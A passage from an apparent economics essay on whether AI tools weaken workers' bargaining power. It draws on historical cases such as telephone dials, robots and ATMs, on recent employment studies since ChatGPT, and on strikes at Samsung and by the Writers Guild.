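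To find out what happened to the women who already had these jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow them from one census to the next, although many had changed their names when they married. They used family trees that people had built on a genealogy website, and compared each operator with working women of a similar age and background in her neighborhood. Ten years later, operators in cities with dial service differed from those in other cities in several ways:

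- They were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators, a drop of about a third.
- Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job.
- Those who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

A government report from 1933 describes what happened to 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back at the telephone company and 33 worked elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants, often for less money. The other 27 apparently had no job.

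Younger women who would have become operators did much better. The shares who were employed, in school, or married did not change after a city switched. More of them became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, or worked in restaurants, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that the extra competition lowered wages in general, but they could not rule out a fall of as much as 10 percent.

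The source of the new jobs is unclear, but Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for the women who were now available. Most of the additional secretaries worked in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Cheaper telephone calls can't explain the new jobs, because AT&T usually raised its rates when it installed dials. Dialing also saved other businesses little time, probably less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. In the cities that suffered most at the start of the Great Depression, however, employment among young women fell after the switch. Employers in manufacturing cities, where most jobs went to men, also seem to have been less likely to create new work for women.

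The dial must have made operators' strikes less disruptive. In a city with manual exchanges, a walkout by all the operators would stop almost every call. After the switch to dial, local calls would continue during a strike, which would mainly disrupt long-distance calls, information and emergency services. The women who handled these services needed more experience and may have been harder to replace individually, but there were fewer of them in each city and they could stop less of the traffic.

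The dial did not destroy the operators' independent unions, because company unions had replaced them in the early 1920s, before most cities switched. AT&T's local companies may have preferred to automate where workers had organized. After adjusting for other differences, cities where operators had a union by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940, when only 13 percent of all cities in the comparison had it. But the link disappears in some versions of the analysis, and a city's size mattered far more. AT&T mainly wanted to avoid the rapidly rising cost of connecting calls by hand in a growing network.

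The younger women's new jobs probably gave them less collective leverage than the old ones would have, a loss that employment figures would not have shown. Operators worked together for one company, and a whole city depended on them. Secretaries worked for many different employers and were becoming more spread out across industries. The top five industries accounted for 63 percent of young women's secretarial jobs in 1910 and 46 percent in 1940. A strike by all of a city's typists would have caused inconvenience, but it would have been very difficult to organize.

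### Industrial robots

Industrial robots are harder to classify, because *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) calls them "fully autonomous", meaning that they run without a human operator. They weld, paint or pack by following a program that a person wrote, and about two thirds of their cost goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain them. They don't decide what to make or how to make it, so a ban on AI agents would probably not cover them.

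Between 1993 and 2007, American firms added about one robot for every thousand workers. To study what this did to local jobs and wages, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated how exposed each American area was to robots. They based this on the industries the area had before the robots came, and on how quickly each of 19 industries had adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States. They used European adoption rates because a local slump or labor dispute might affect both an area's robot purchases and its employment. The more exposed areas had not been doing any worse than the others between 1970 and 1990.

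The table gives their estimates of the effect of one more robot per thousand workers, which is also roughly the total effect of the robots installed in those years:

| | In the area with the robots | In the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a job | Down 0.39 points | Down 0.2 points |
| Average wage | Down 0.77% | Down 0.42% |
| Jobs lost for each robot | About 6 | About 3.3 |

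The national losses are smaller because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods and from the profits. The national figures also depend more on assumptions, since Acemoglu and Restrepo had to model trade between areas. Assembly workers and others in routine manual jobs lost the most. Builders, shop workers and people in personal services also lost jobs, because their customers had less to spend.

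It isn't clear how much of the fall in wages came from weaker bargaining. Employers who need fewer workers may pay less even if nobody bargains. But the threat of buying robots can alone lower wages too, as Agrawal and colleagues argued about AI. The estimates may include some of this effect, since Acemoglu and Restrepo measured where firms *could* use robots profitably and not only where they did. They did not try to separate the effect of the threat from that of lower demand for workers.

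Robots may also have weakened unions by shrinking the workplaces where they were strong. The car industry, long a stronghold of American unions, used 38 percent of all robots. However, areas that did not make cars also lost jobs and pay.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found no similar losses from other machinery or from information technology. This is probably because robots took over workers' tasks, while much other equipment helped workers do theirs. A tool can do either, even if it needs an operator. Supporters of a ban on agents might instead see the finding as evidence that machines are harmful mainly when they can run without a person, but the threshing machine needed operators and still displaced men.

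Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in several countries and found, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo's summary, that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. This is more encouraging than the American result, so it is risky to generalize from that result. But the two studies measure different things, and a comparison of industries can miss job losses in other industries, such as when a waitress loses her job because car workers have stopped eating out.

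### Why there were still bank tellers

American banks began to install cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines took over some of tellers' most common tasks, such as paying out cash and accepting deposits. The economist James Bessen reports in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. But because branches were cheaper to run, banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent.

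These two changes nearly cancel out. With 43 percent more branches and 13 tellers in each instead of 20, urban branches would have needed about 7 percent fewer tellers in total. Bessen's employment data, which cover more than urban branches, show no decline. A column published by the World Economic Forum (2016) reports that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew after cash machines became common.

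Tellers also spent less time counting money and more time getting to know customers, especially small-business owners, and selling them profitable services. A bank could lose those customers if a good teller left. Some tellers may therefore have become harder to replace, although Bessen does not measure their bargaining power.

Bessen thinks tellers kept their jobs because banks opened more branches and because the remaining work became more valuable. But his branch figures end in 2004, before people could do most of their banking on a phone. A banking app is a tool too, and unlike a cash machine, it gives banks a reason to close branches.

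During the 19th century, power looms eliminated 98 percent of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers grew. Factories must therefore have sold more than 50 times as much cloth as before. The count of factory weavers leaves out the hand weavers who lost their work to the factories.

The new factory jobs paid poorly for decades. According to Bessen, factory wages stagnated until technical skills and training became standardized, and then rose sharply. When every firm uses a new technology in its own way, a skill learned in one job is worth little to other employers, so it doesn't improve a worker's outside option in the wage formula, and other firms don't bid up her pay. Once mills used similar looms and methods, a weaver could threaten to leave for another mill. Bessen thinks something similar has happened with computers.

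Standard skills can also make a worker easier to replace, because weavers from the mill next door could do her job. Her wage can therefore rise even as her employer loses less if she quits.

Computers have helped some workers much more than others. Desktop publishing eliminated typographers' jobs but created jobs for graphic designers. The top tenth of designers became very well paid, but when Bessen was writing, the median designer's pay had hardly changed in 30 years. He attributed this to schools that taught outdated skills and to employers who had little reason to train people who might leave. The work gave typical designers no more bargaining power than before.

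### Whether displaced workers could move again

These machines displaced workers while leaving every important decision to humans, so displacement does not require autonomy. But none of them made human labor unnecessary in general. When a machine took over one kind of work, other jobs appeared, though often in a later decade and for different people. Some of these jobs gave workers more leverage than they had lost. A laborer who left his village for a factory joined hundreds of others, and together they could stop production by striking, which was hard for laborers scattered across farms.

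Each of these machines did one kind of work, such as threshing grain or connecting telephone calls, so a displaced worker only had to find work that one machine could not do. Some of the changes were also small or slow compared with what people expect from AI. The telephone dial eliminated about 2 percent of jobs for young women in the cities that adopted it, and it took almost 60 years to reach AT&T's entire network. The threshing machine did more damage, because it took away most of the winter earnings of farm laborers, who were the largest group of workers in most English counties.

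A broadly capable AI tool could close much of this route. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of a doctor who hires a stenographer to take notes on patients. "Medical stenographer" was a new job title at the time, and the work could absorb women who would otherwise have become operators. A doctor with the same idea today can buy software that writes the notes. The software is a tool, because the doctor still decides what to ask and checks and signs the notes, but the idea no longer creates a job. If this happened to most new uses for labor, displaced people would keep moving into jobs just as tools took over those jobs.

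AI tools would still leave people some work. Somebody has to check the notes, and the doctor may see more patients if there is less paperwork. Tools that save a lot of money would also leave customers with more to spend on other things. The telephone dial saved other businesses almost nothing, yet employers still found new work for young women. Physical jobs may absorb many people as long as robots remain limited, as they do in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

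In 2015, Bessen expected people to remain better than machines at dealing with other people. His examples were the financial adviser who calms clients when markets fall and the doctor who guides a patient through a difficult choice. He wrote that computer scientists did not expect machines to do this anytime soon. Many people now take their financial and medical worries to a chatbot. They may still prefer a human, and some will pay for one, but a list of things machines can't do has become a weak basis for predicting where displaced workers will go.

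The telephone operators' history also suggests that displaced workers can find new jobs more easily than they can regain leverage. Dockworkers, miners and oil workers are well known for their leverage because their strikes halt so much other activity. To recover their leverage, people displaced by AI tools would need equally essential work. They would also have to organize there before another tool arrived, whereas industrial workers had decades to organize.

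## What AI has done to jobs and pay so far

Economists have found no general loss of jobs in the roughly four years since ChatGPT was released in November 2022. But US employers are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, and economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI. There is less evidence on pay, and very little of it shows directly whether workers have become easier to replace.

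### Chat assistants in 2023 and 2024

The earliest studies come closest to testing AI tools without autonomous agents, because chatbots at the time could do little more than answer their users. In the customer service study that Autor cites, for example, the AI suggested replies and a person decided what to send.

Some of the first losses appeared on websites where freelancers sell their work. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one such site had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. If both figures describe the same writers, each job paid about 3 percent less on average. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 percent.

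Freelancers negotiate pay for each job, so a client with a new AI tool can offer less immediately. Employees' pay changes more slowly. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official records of earnings and hours. According to Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026), the study found that AI had little effect on either in the two years after ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence that chatbots did not cause pay to collapse, but AI can now do far more than it could then.

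### How much people hand over

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. It matches conversations to the tasks that make up each occupation, and Claude classifies how the person was using it.

As in the data that Korinek and colleagues used, a conversation counts as automated if the person delegates a task. For example, the person might give a single instruction to translate a document, or ask Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. A conversation counts as augmented if the person is learning something, working through a task with Claude, or getting feedback.

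Neither kind of use is clearly dominant. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the share of conversations in which people delegated a complete task had risen from 27 to 39 percent. By January 2026, Anthropic found that augmented use had grown again, to just over half of conversations on Claude's website.

In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) also rated how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 to 5. Claude Code, a product that can work alone for hours, scored 0.37 points higher on average than Anthropic's chat products. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same tasks. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat products and a single prompt in Claude Code. Most of the gap remained when both used the same model, which supports the view that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability.

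Automated use in this sense includes both tools and agents. The records can't show what happens after a session ends, such as whether anyone checks a translation before sending it to a customer.

### Fewer first jobs

The most closely watched evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updated in August 2026. It uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees each month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

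Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors describe this as a 19 percent gap, since 89 percent of the starting level is 19 percent less than 110 percent.

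Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

The gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers left or lost exposed jobs less often than before. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, similarly reports few layoffs but reduced hiring.

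A study of productivity can be misleading about jobs, because a tool that makes beginners better at their work doesn't guarantee that employers will hire them. The AI assistant in the early study of customer service helped novices most. Yet customer service is one of two exposed occupations that SIEPR, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, uses to illustrate the job losses among young workers. Older workers' employment in these occupations stayed fairly stable or grew.

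Young people's employment fell most where people used Claude to automate tasks. In occupations one standard deviation higher on automated use, employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower. Using Claude to augment work had no clear relationship with young people's employment, and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

Two details suggest that this did not require agents. The main measure of automated use came from Claude's consumer app in early 2025, so it mostly measured people giving tasks to a chatbot. The gap had also already reached 15 percent by July 2025, when most use of Claude was still conversation, according to Anthropic. If AI caused the gap, tools probably caused most of it. The payroll records can't confirm this because they don't show whether an employer used AI, or what kind.

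### AI, remote work or something else

Lambert and Schindler think economists have been too quick to blame AI. They suspect the main cause is working from home, which makes it harder to supervise beginners and slows their learning. A company whose staff are rarely in the office might therefore prefer people who already know the job.

The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because they fall on many of the same people. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for exposure to both, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. Lambert and Schindler analyzed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. High exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work, each considered on its own, predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included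 both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

They also found that firms and regions that had actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than similar firms and regions.

The timing also helps their case. The junior share of new hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out (forklightning, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*).

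Brynjolfsson and his coauthors tested several rival explanations on their own data. The table compares young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, after adjusting for other differences between those occupations:

| Adjustment | Gap at ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points |
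| All three | 8 points |

Remote work explains little of the gap in these data. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, exposure to AI still predicted less junior hiring. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online résumés and job advertisements instead of payrolls.

Education is a more serious problem for the claim that AI caused the gap. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as worse schooling during the pandemic. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so AI itself may have hurt graduates, in which case adjusting for education would hide part of its effect.

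The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and those 2 points could be due to chance. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the update by the same economists, attributes most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration.

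Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was also unsteady before ChatGPT. It rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations early in the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall could be the end of a boom. The other 17 are harder to explain this way, because they came after relative employment had returned to its earlier level in late 2022.

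Unemployment figures give less reason to blame AI. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are considerably more likely to work in exposed occupations. This suggests that a weak economy is hurting young people in general. However, the change in the payroll data may not appear in unemployment figures, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop counts as employed.

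Firms that spend heavily on AI still seem to be hiring beginners. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the financial company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12 percent in the two years after they adopted it. This is encouraging, but AI may not have caused the growth, because firms that are doing well can afford both more software and more staff.

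AI has probably contributed to the fall in hiring of young people, because the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked and is largest where people use AI to automate tasks. Nobody has convincingly measured how much it contributed. The two main suspected causes, AI and remote work, may have acted together, since firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

### Pay has changed less than hiring

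Payroll data so far show that fewer young people are getting jobs in occupations exposed to AI, but pay in those occupations has not fallen far behind. This is nearly the reverse of the earlier example, in which a tool cuts a technician's pay but no one loses a job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay had changed at about the same rate in occupations more and less exposed to AI, for workers of all ages. People who stayed at the same firm got somewhat smaller raises in exposed jobs, which might reflect weaker bargaining power, but older workers who changed firms did slightly better in those jobs. These figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the highly paid occupations where exposure is greatest.

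Other studies have found different effects on pay. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Azar and colleagues in which average wages at firms exposed to AI fell by 4.5 percent, and starting wages for junior positions by 6.3 percent. Temple University (2026) reports that its economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent negative effect in those exposed to AI.

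Workers can also lose leverage while their pay holds steady. Employers seldom cut the wages of current staff, so a change in bargaining power may take years to affect their pay. A junior analyst may earn the same as last year, but if other firms have stopped hiring junior analysts, her alternatives to her current job are worse, and she might discover this only when she asks for a raise.

If firms train few beginners now, there will be fewer experienced workers to hire in ten years, and those who remain may be harder to replace. This would last only as long as AI could not do their work too.

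In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 57 percent said AI had made their skills more valuable. Those who automated most were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding another job. They may be right about the value of their work, but a tool can make someone both more productive and easier to replace. Respondents were more worried about beginners, and over a third thought a junior colleague had a better than 60 percent chance of losing their job within a year. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, so the sample is far from typical.

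### A company where agents outwork people

Most of this evidence concerns people using chatbots or an unspecified kind of AI. Anthropic has published data on its own workplace, which relies heavily on agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six hours for every human hour. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Anthropic sells these agents and is unusually eager to use them, so it is a poor guide to how quickly other companies will change.

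Even there, people remained the bottleneck, and agents often stopped because nobody was free to answer them. Employees outside technical roles would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent the following spring, and that agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, makes the weaker claim that waiting for people caused 80 percent of the delays.

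This supports the argument that AI leaves people with essential work. If a law required people to approve every important decision, their attention would be even scarcer, and an employee who kept several agents running would be expensive to lose.

But junior technical positions fell from 27 to 9 percent of Anthropic's hiring, according to Business Today, and hiring managers put more weight on judgment and the ability to work independently. Employees' attention was also in short supply, so they built software to monitor their agents, which could let each person supervise more of them.

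### What writers won by striking

Strikes and union contracts are more direct evidence of leverage than employment is. The Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, went on strike in 2023. According to Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market*, writers feared that studios would use AI to write first drafts and then hire writers to edit those drafts, for less time and less money.

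The plan the writers feared required only an AI tool, since people would still have decided what to make and finished every script. Writers would have kept some work but lost much of their pay. Equitable Growth credits the union's strength with preventing the worst of this. Like the technicians in the earlier example, writers were much harder to replace all at once than one at a time.

The writers had two advantages that many other workers lack. They already had a strong union when AI arrived, and it was not yet good enough to write scripts without them.

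Employers can also use AI to strengthen their own bargaining position. Equitable Growth cites an estimate that about 70 percent of American workers may already be subject to electronic monitoring in the workplace. It also cites research showing that some employers use AI to set individual workers' pay. An employer who could predict the lowest wage each worker would accept could keep more of the value they produce, even if workers were as hard to replace as ever. Monitoring could also make it riskier for workers to organize.

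A contract like the writers' protects people who already work in the industry. It would do less for the young people in the payroll data, most of whom lost out because employers never hired them.

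## Whether small groups of essential workers keep leverage

The film and television writers won their contract partly because the studios could not replace thousands of them at once. AI tools could leave other industries with far fewer workers, each of whom could stop much more production than a worker can now. Even if most people lost their leverage, a small group of essential workers might have a great deal. They could use it to protect everyone else, or only to raise their own pay.

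### Power from a position in production

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000), distinguishes between associational power, which workers get by forming unions and parties, and structural power, which comes from their place in the economy. Workers can have structural power without being organized, but they usually need some organization to use it.

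Beverly Silver, in *Forces of Labor* (2003), describes two kinds of structural power that workers can have. They have marketplace bargaining power if their skills are scarce, if few people are unemployed, or if they can live without a wage. They have workplace bargaining power if their part of production is so closely tied to the rest that a small stoppage spreads. For example, a rail strike can shut a car factory that keeps no stock of parts.

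The technician in the earlier example lost marketplace power when a tool made her easy to replace. But automation can also increase workplace power, as the assembly line did. According to Silver, a few well-placed activists could stop an entire assembly-line plant, and a strike at a plant that made a key part could stop a whole corporation. American car workers used this power to build strong unions in the 1930s. Observers in the early 20th century had been sure that the line would destroy the labor movement, because it made craft skills obsolete and let employers hire newcomers divided by ethnicity.

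People now make similar predictions about AI. An opinion essay in The New Republic argues that AI eliminates people's roles before they can develop a common identity, which leaves them too few and too scattered to organize. This may well be true of people who lose their jobs, but those who still run the machines may work side by side and know exactly what they can stop.

### Five hundred operators

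Suppose a plant earns $50 million a day and employs 50,000 people. After it automates, 500 operators with AI tools produce the same output. If everyone strikes, the cost to the plant is:

*loss per striker per day = daily earnings × share of output stopped ÷ number of strikers*

| | 50,000 workers | 500 operators | 500 operators, and a standby crew restores 80% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per day | $50 million | $50 million | $10 million |
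| Loss per striker per day | $1,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss in a 90-day strike | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of a $100,000 raise for everyone | $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |

The plant's 500 operators can cause the same total loss as the 50,000 workers before them, and they are much cheaper to satisfy. A $100,000 raise for every operator would cost the plant one day's earnings a year, while the same raise for 50,000 workers would cost 100 days' earnings.

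Employers may pay such people well even without a strike. Wright describes "efficiency wages", which are higher than the market rate and give workers a reason not to shirk when employers can't easily watch them. An operator on such a wage also has more to lose by striking.

Keeping a standby crew can cost far less than a strike. If the plant kept 100 trained people in reserve at $300,000 a year each, it would spend $30 million a year to save $3.6 billion in a 90-day strike. That would be worthwhile if it expected such a strike more than once every 120 years. AI tools could lower that cost further, because a tool that helps newcomers do the job would also help replacements. Fifty thousand workers are much harder to replace this way, even if each of them has less power.

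The table also assumes that the plant loses the sale of everything it doesn't make during the strike. It would lose less if it had goods in its warehouse or if its customers were willing to wait.

### From coal to oil

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that coal gave workers unusual power because an industrial country's energy had to pass through a few mines, railways and docks. Miners also worked underground, where managers could not easily supervise them. Together, miners, railway workers and dockers could cut off most of the energy supply, and Mitchell thinks they used this power to win the right to vote and welfare programs.

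Oil needed fewer workers than coal for the same energy, and they worked above ground, where managers could watch them. Pipelines replaced railway workers, and a company could send tankers to a different port if there was a strike. Mitchell argues that oil workers often had less leverage than miners because oil companies had other routes and suppliers. By the arithmetic of the plant example, each oil worker should have had more. A company that ran AI in data centers in several countries could likewise shift work away from a strike.

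Oil workers have sometimes been extremely powerful. When Iran's oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978, production fell from almost six million barrels a day to less than two million within weeks. Troops occupied the oilfields and many strikers went back, but they walked out again in December and stopped exports. The Shah left the country in January 1979. The strike hurt him because his government depended on oil revenue and he could not bypass his own oilfields. But the oil workers did not bring him down by themselves, since there were also huge protests and strikes in other industries.

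Silver notes that small groups of workers in export industries have often been able to disrupt an entire national economy. She argues that employers who move production to escape strong unions tend to create new ones where they go. Manufacturers who went to Brazil, South Africa and South Korea for cheap labor soon faced powerful labor movements there. Employers can't count on moving to keep them away from strong unions permanently, but the workers they leave behind do lose their leverage.

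### Controllers and dockworkers

Air traffic controllers, Autor's example of workers with necessary and scarce expertise, have shown that such workers can have little leverage. About 13,000 American controllers went on strike in August 1981 for higher pay and a shorter week. The law prohibited strikes by federal employees, and President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had refused to strike kept enough planes flying for the strike to fail, and airline pilots continued to work.

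The government needed years to rebuild the workforce, so the controllers were hard to replace. They lost because the government had a standby crew and was willing to take the losses the strike caused. A strike works only if it causes greater losses than the other side will accept, and a government that wants to set an example may accept large ones.

Dockworkers have done much better. Gangs of men used to carry cargo on and off ships by hand, until containers and cranes eliminated most of this work. On the American West Coast, the union agreed in 1960 to let employers bring in machines in return for job guarantees and better pensions. The remaining dockworkers could each delay far more cargo than before, and they became some of the best-paid manual workers in the country.

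In October 2024, roughly 45,000 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts stopped work for three days. They won a raise of about 62 percent over six years. The contract they ratified in February 2025 kept a ban on fully automated equipment and tied some semi-automated cranes to additional jobs.

Unlike the controllers, the dockworkers could strike legally, and employers had no reserve of people who could unload the ships. President Biden could have asked a court to suspend the strike for 80 days, but he declined to do so a month before an election. Both groups could stop a large part of the economy, but their results differed, mainly because of the law, the supply of replacements and the government's attitude.

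### A strike threat in automated chip plants

Samsung Electronics is a more recent test case. Its chip plants are among the most automated factories in the world, and when workers went on strike in July 2024, automation seemed to have removed their leverage. About 5,000 workers took part, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026), or roughly 6,000, according to Fortune (2024). Samsung said the strike did not disrupt production, and TrendForce pointed out at the time that automated chip factories need few people.

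The next walkout, on the night of April 23, 2026, had a larger effect. Many workers attended a protest instead of their shift, and production fell by 58 percent in the foundry business, which makes chips designed by other companies, and by 18 percent in memory chips, according to Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (2026). These are the union's figures for one night, so they may exaggerate the damage. Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* attributes the difference to the foundry lines being less automated and so more dependent on labor.

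A longer strike might have hurt the memory lines much more. An engineer cited by TrendForce warned that without enough staff, machines would gradually stop running and disrupt the rest of the line. Restarting and stabilizing the lines could take two to three weeks after the strike.

Samsung's unions planned an 18-day strike from May 21 and expected more than 45,000 people to take part. That is less than 0.1% of South Korea's population, but Samsung accounts for nearly a quarter of the country's exports. Estimates of the damage varied widely. The Straits Times' *South Korea court orders Samsung union strike to not impact chip volume* reports that the prime minister put it at up to 1 trillion won a day if the chip factory stayed shut. Gioino's *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung’s memory chip plants* (2026) reports that a JPMorgan analyst expected lost revenue of just over 4 trillion won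 for all 18 days. The first estimate works out to up to about $15,000 per striker per day, and the second to about $3,300.

The workers also had marketplace power. Samsung's rival SK hynix had agreed in September 2025 to pay its employees 10 percent of operating profit for ten years, with no cap on individual bonuses. By Gioino's figures, this came to more than $460,000 per worker for 2026. The union's chairman said about 200 Samsung employees had left for SK hynix in four months.

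Samsung settled about an hour before the strike was due to begin. It agreed to put 10.5 percent of its chip division's operating profit into a special bonus, and International Business Times' *Samsung Electronics Union Delays Strike After Tentative Deal* reports that this will continue for ten years if profits stay above certain thresholds. The Korea Herald's *Samsung seals strike-averting wage deal amid bonus backlash* gives the union's estimates of total bonuses for 2026 if the company earns 300 trillion won:

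| Employees | Expected bonus |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | About 600 million won ($400,000) |
| Foundry and other chips | 200 million won or more ($130,000) |
| Phones, televisions and appliances | Several million won (a few thousand dollars) |

Foundry workers had stopped a much larger share of their production in April than memory workers had, but they could expect bonuses only about a third as large, because bonuses followed profits. In the wage formula, workers bargain over a surplus, and AI companies' demand for memory chips had made that surplus enormous. There was much less to bargain over in the 2024 strike, which followed a downturn in which the chip division had lost money, and far fewer people took part. Automation clearly did not remove these workers' leverage, but it is hard to know how much they would have in an ordinary year.

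### Strike bans and factories without people

The law had already weakened the threat before the two sides settled. On May 18, a South Korean court ordered the unions to maintain normal levels of safety operations and of work that prevented damage to products during any strike. Reuters' *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike* (2026) reports that each of the two main unions faced fines of 100 million won a day if it disobeyed. Samsung's shares rose as much as 6.7 percent that morning, compared with 1.4 percent for the overall stock market, which suggests that investors thought the ruling mattered. The government could also have ordered emergency arbitration, which prohibits industrial action for 30 days.

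A dispute at Samsung Biologics, a drug manufacturer in the same group, went further. Kim reports in *Court curbs Samsung Biologics union's second strike, expanding ban to 9 processes* (2026) that in October 2026 a court raised the number of production processes that had to continue during a strike from three to nine. The union then limited its next strike to supporting work such as quality control and logistics. About 500 of the union's 4,000 members took part, and the company reported no disruption to production, according to UA.News' *Samsung Biologics union to vote on joining FKTU*.

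These workers still had a right to strike, but they could use it mainly where a strike did little damage. Small essential workforces are especially vulnerable to this kind of rule because the more harm a group can do by stopping work, the easier it is to persuade a court or a government to forbid it. In the plant example, an order keeping 400 of the 500 operators at work might leave the other 100 with almost no leverage.

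Samsung also plans to run chip factories without any production staff by 2030, the same target date as SK hynix, Intel and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Clubic reports that on the packaging lines Samsung has already converted, staffing has fallen by about 85 percent and equipment failures by nearly 90 percent. These lines are only a small part of production, so the results may not carry over to the rest. Samsung announced the goal in 2023, well before the strike threat, and says its purpose is efficiency and quality, but expensive strikes give any company another reason to automate.

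A factory without operators would still depend on people outside it. Chen reports in *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (2026) that a strike by ready-mixed concrete drivers disrupted building work at major chip plants in June 2026. Electricians, equipment suppliers and power station workers could cause similar disruption. To be safe from strikes, an elite would have to automate or control all of these groups, along with its own soldiers and police.

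### The people who build the AI

In an economy that ran on AI tools, the most important workers might be the few thousand people who develop them. OpenAI's employees have already used this kind of leverage. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

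Few strikes have succeeded so quickly. The employees had scarce skills and excellent prospects elsewhere, and the company would have been worth very little without them. They also had a financial motive, because a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company's survival. AI developers' leverage does not necessarily serve the public. People disagree about whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, but it belonged to a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity, and its own employees overruled it.

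In 2018, thousands of Google employees tried to use their leverage on behalf of other people by signing a letter against a contract to analyze drone footage for the US military, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. In February 2025, it dropped that promise. The promise was part of a statement of principles that Google could change at any time, much as the temporary tax cuts in Acemoglu and Robinson's model could be reversed.

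AI developers may also be working to make themselves less necessary, as Anthropic's heavy use of its own agents suggests. A ban on agents would preserve more of the developers' leverage, but better coding tools could still make it easier for a company to replace those who quit.

### Bargaining for everyone else

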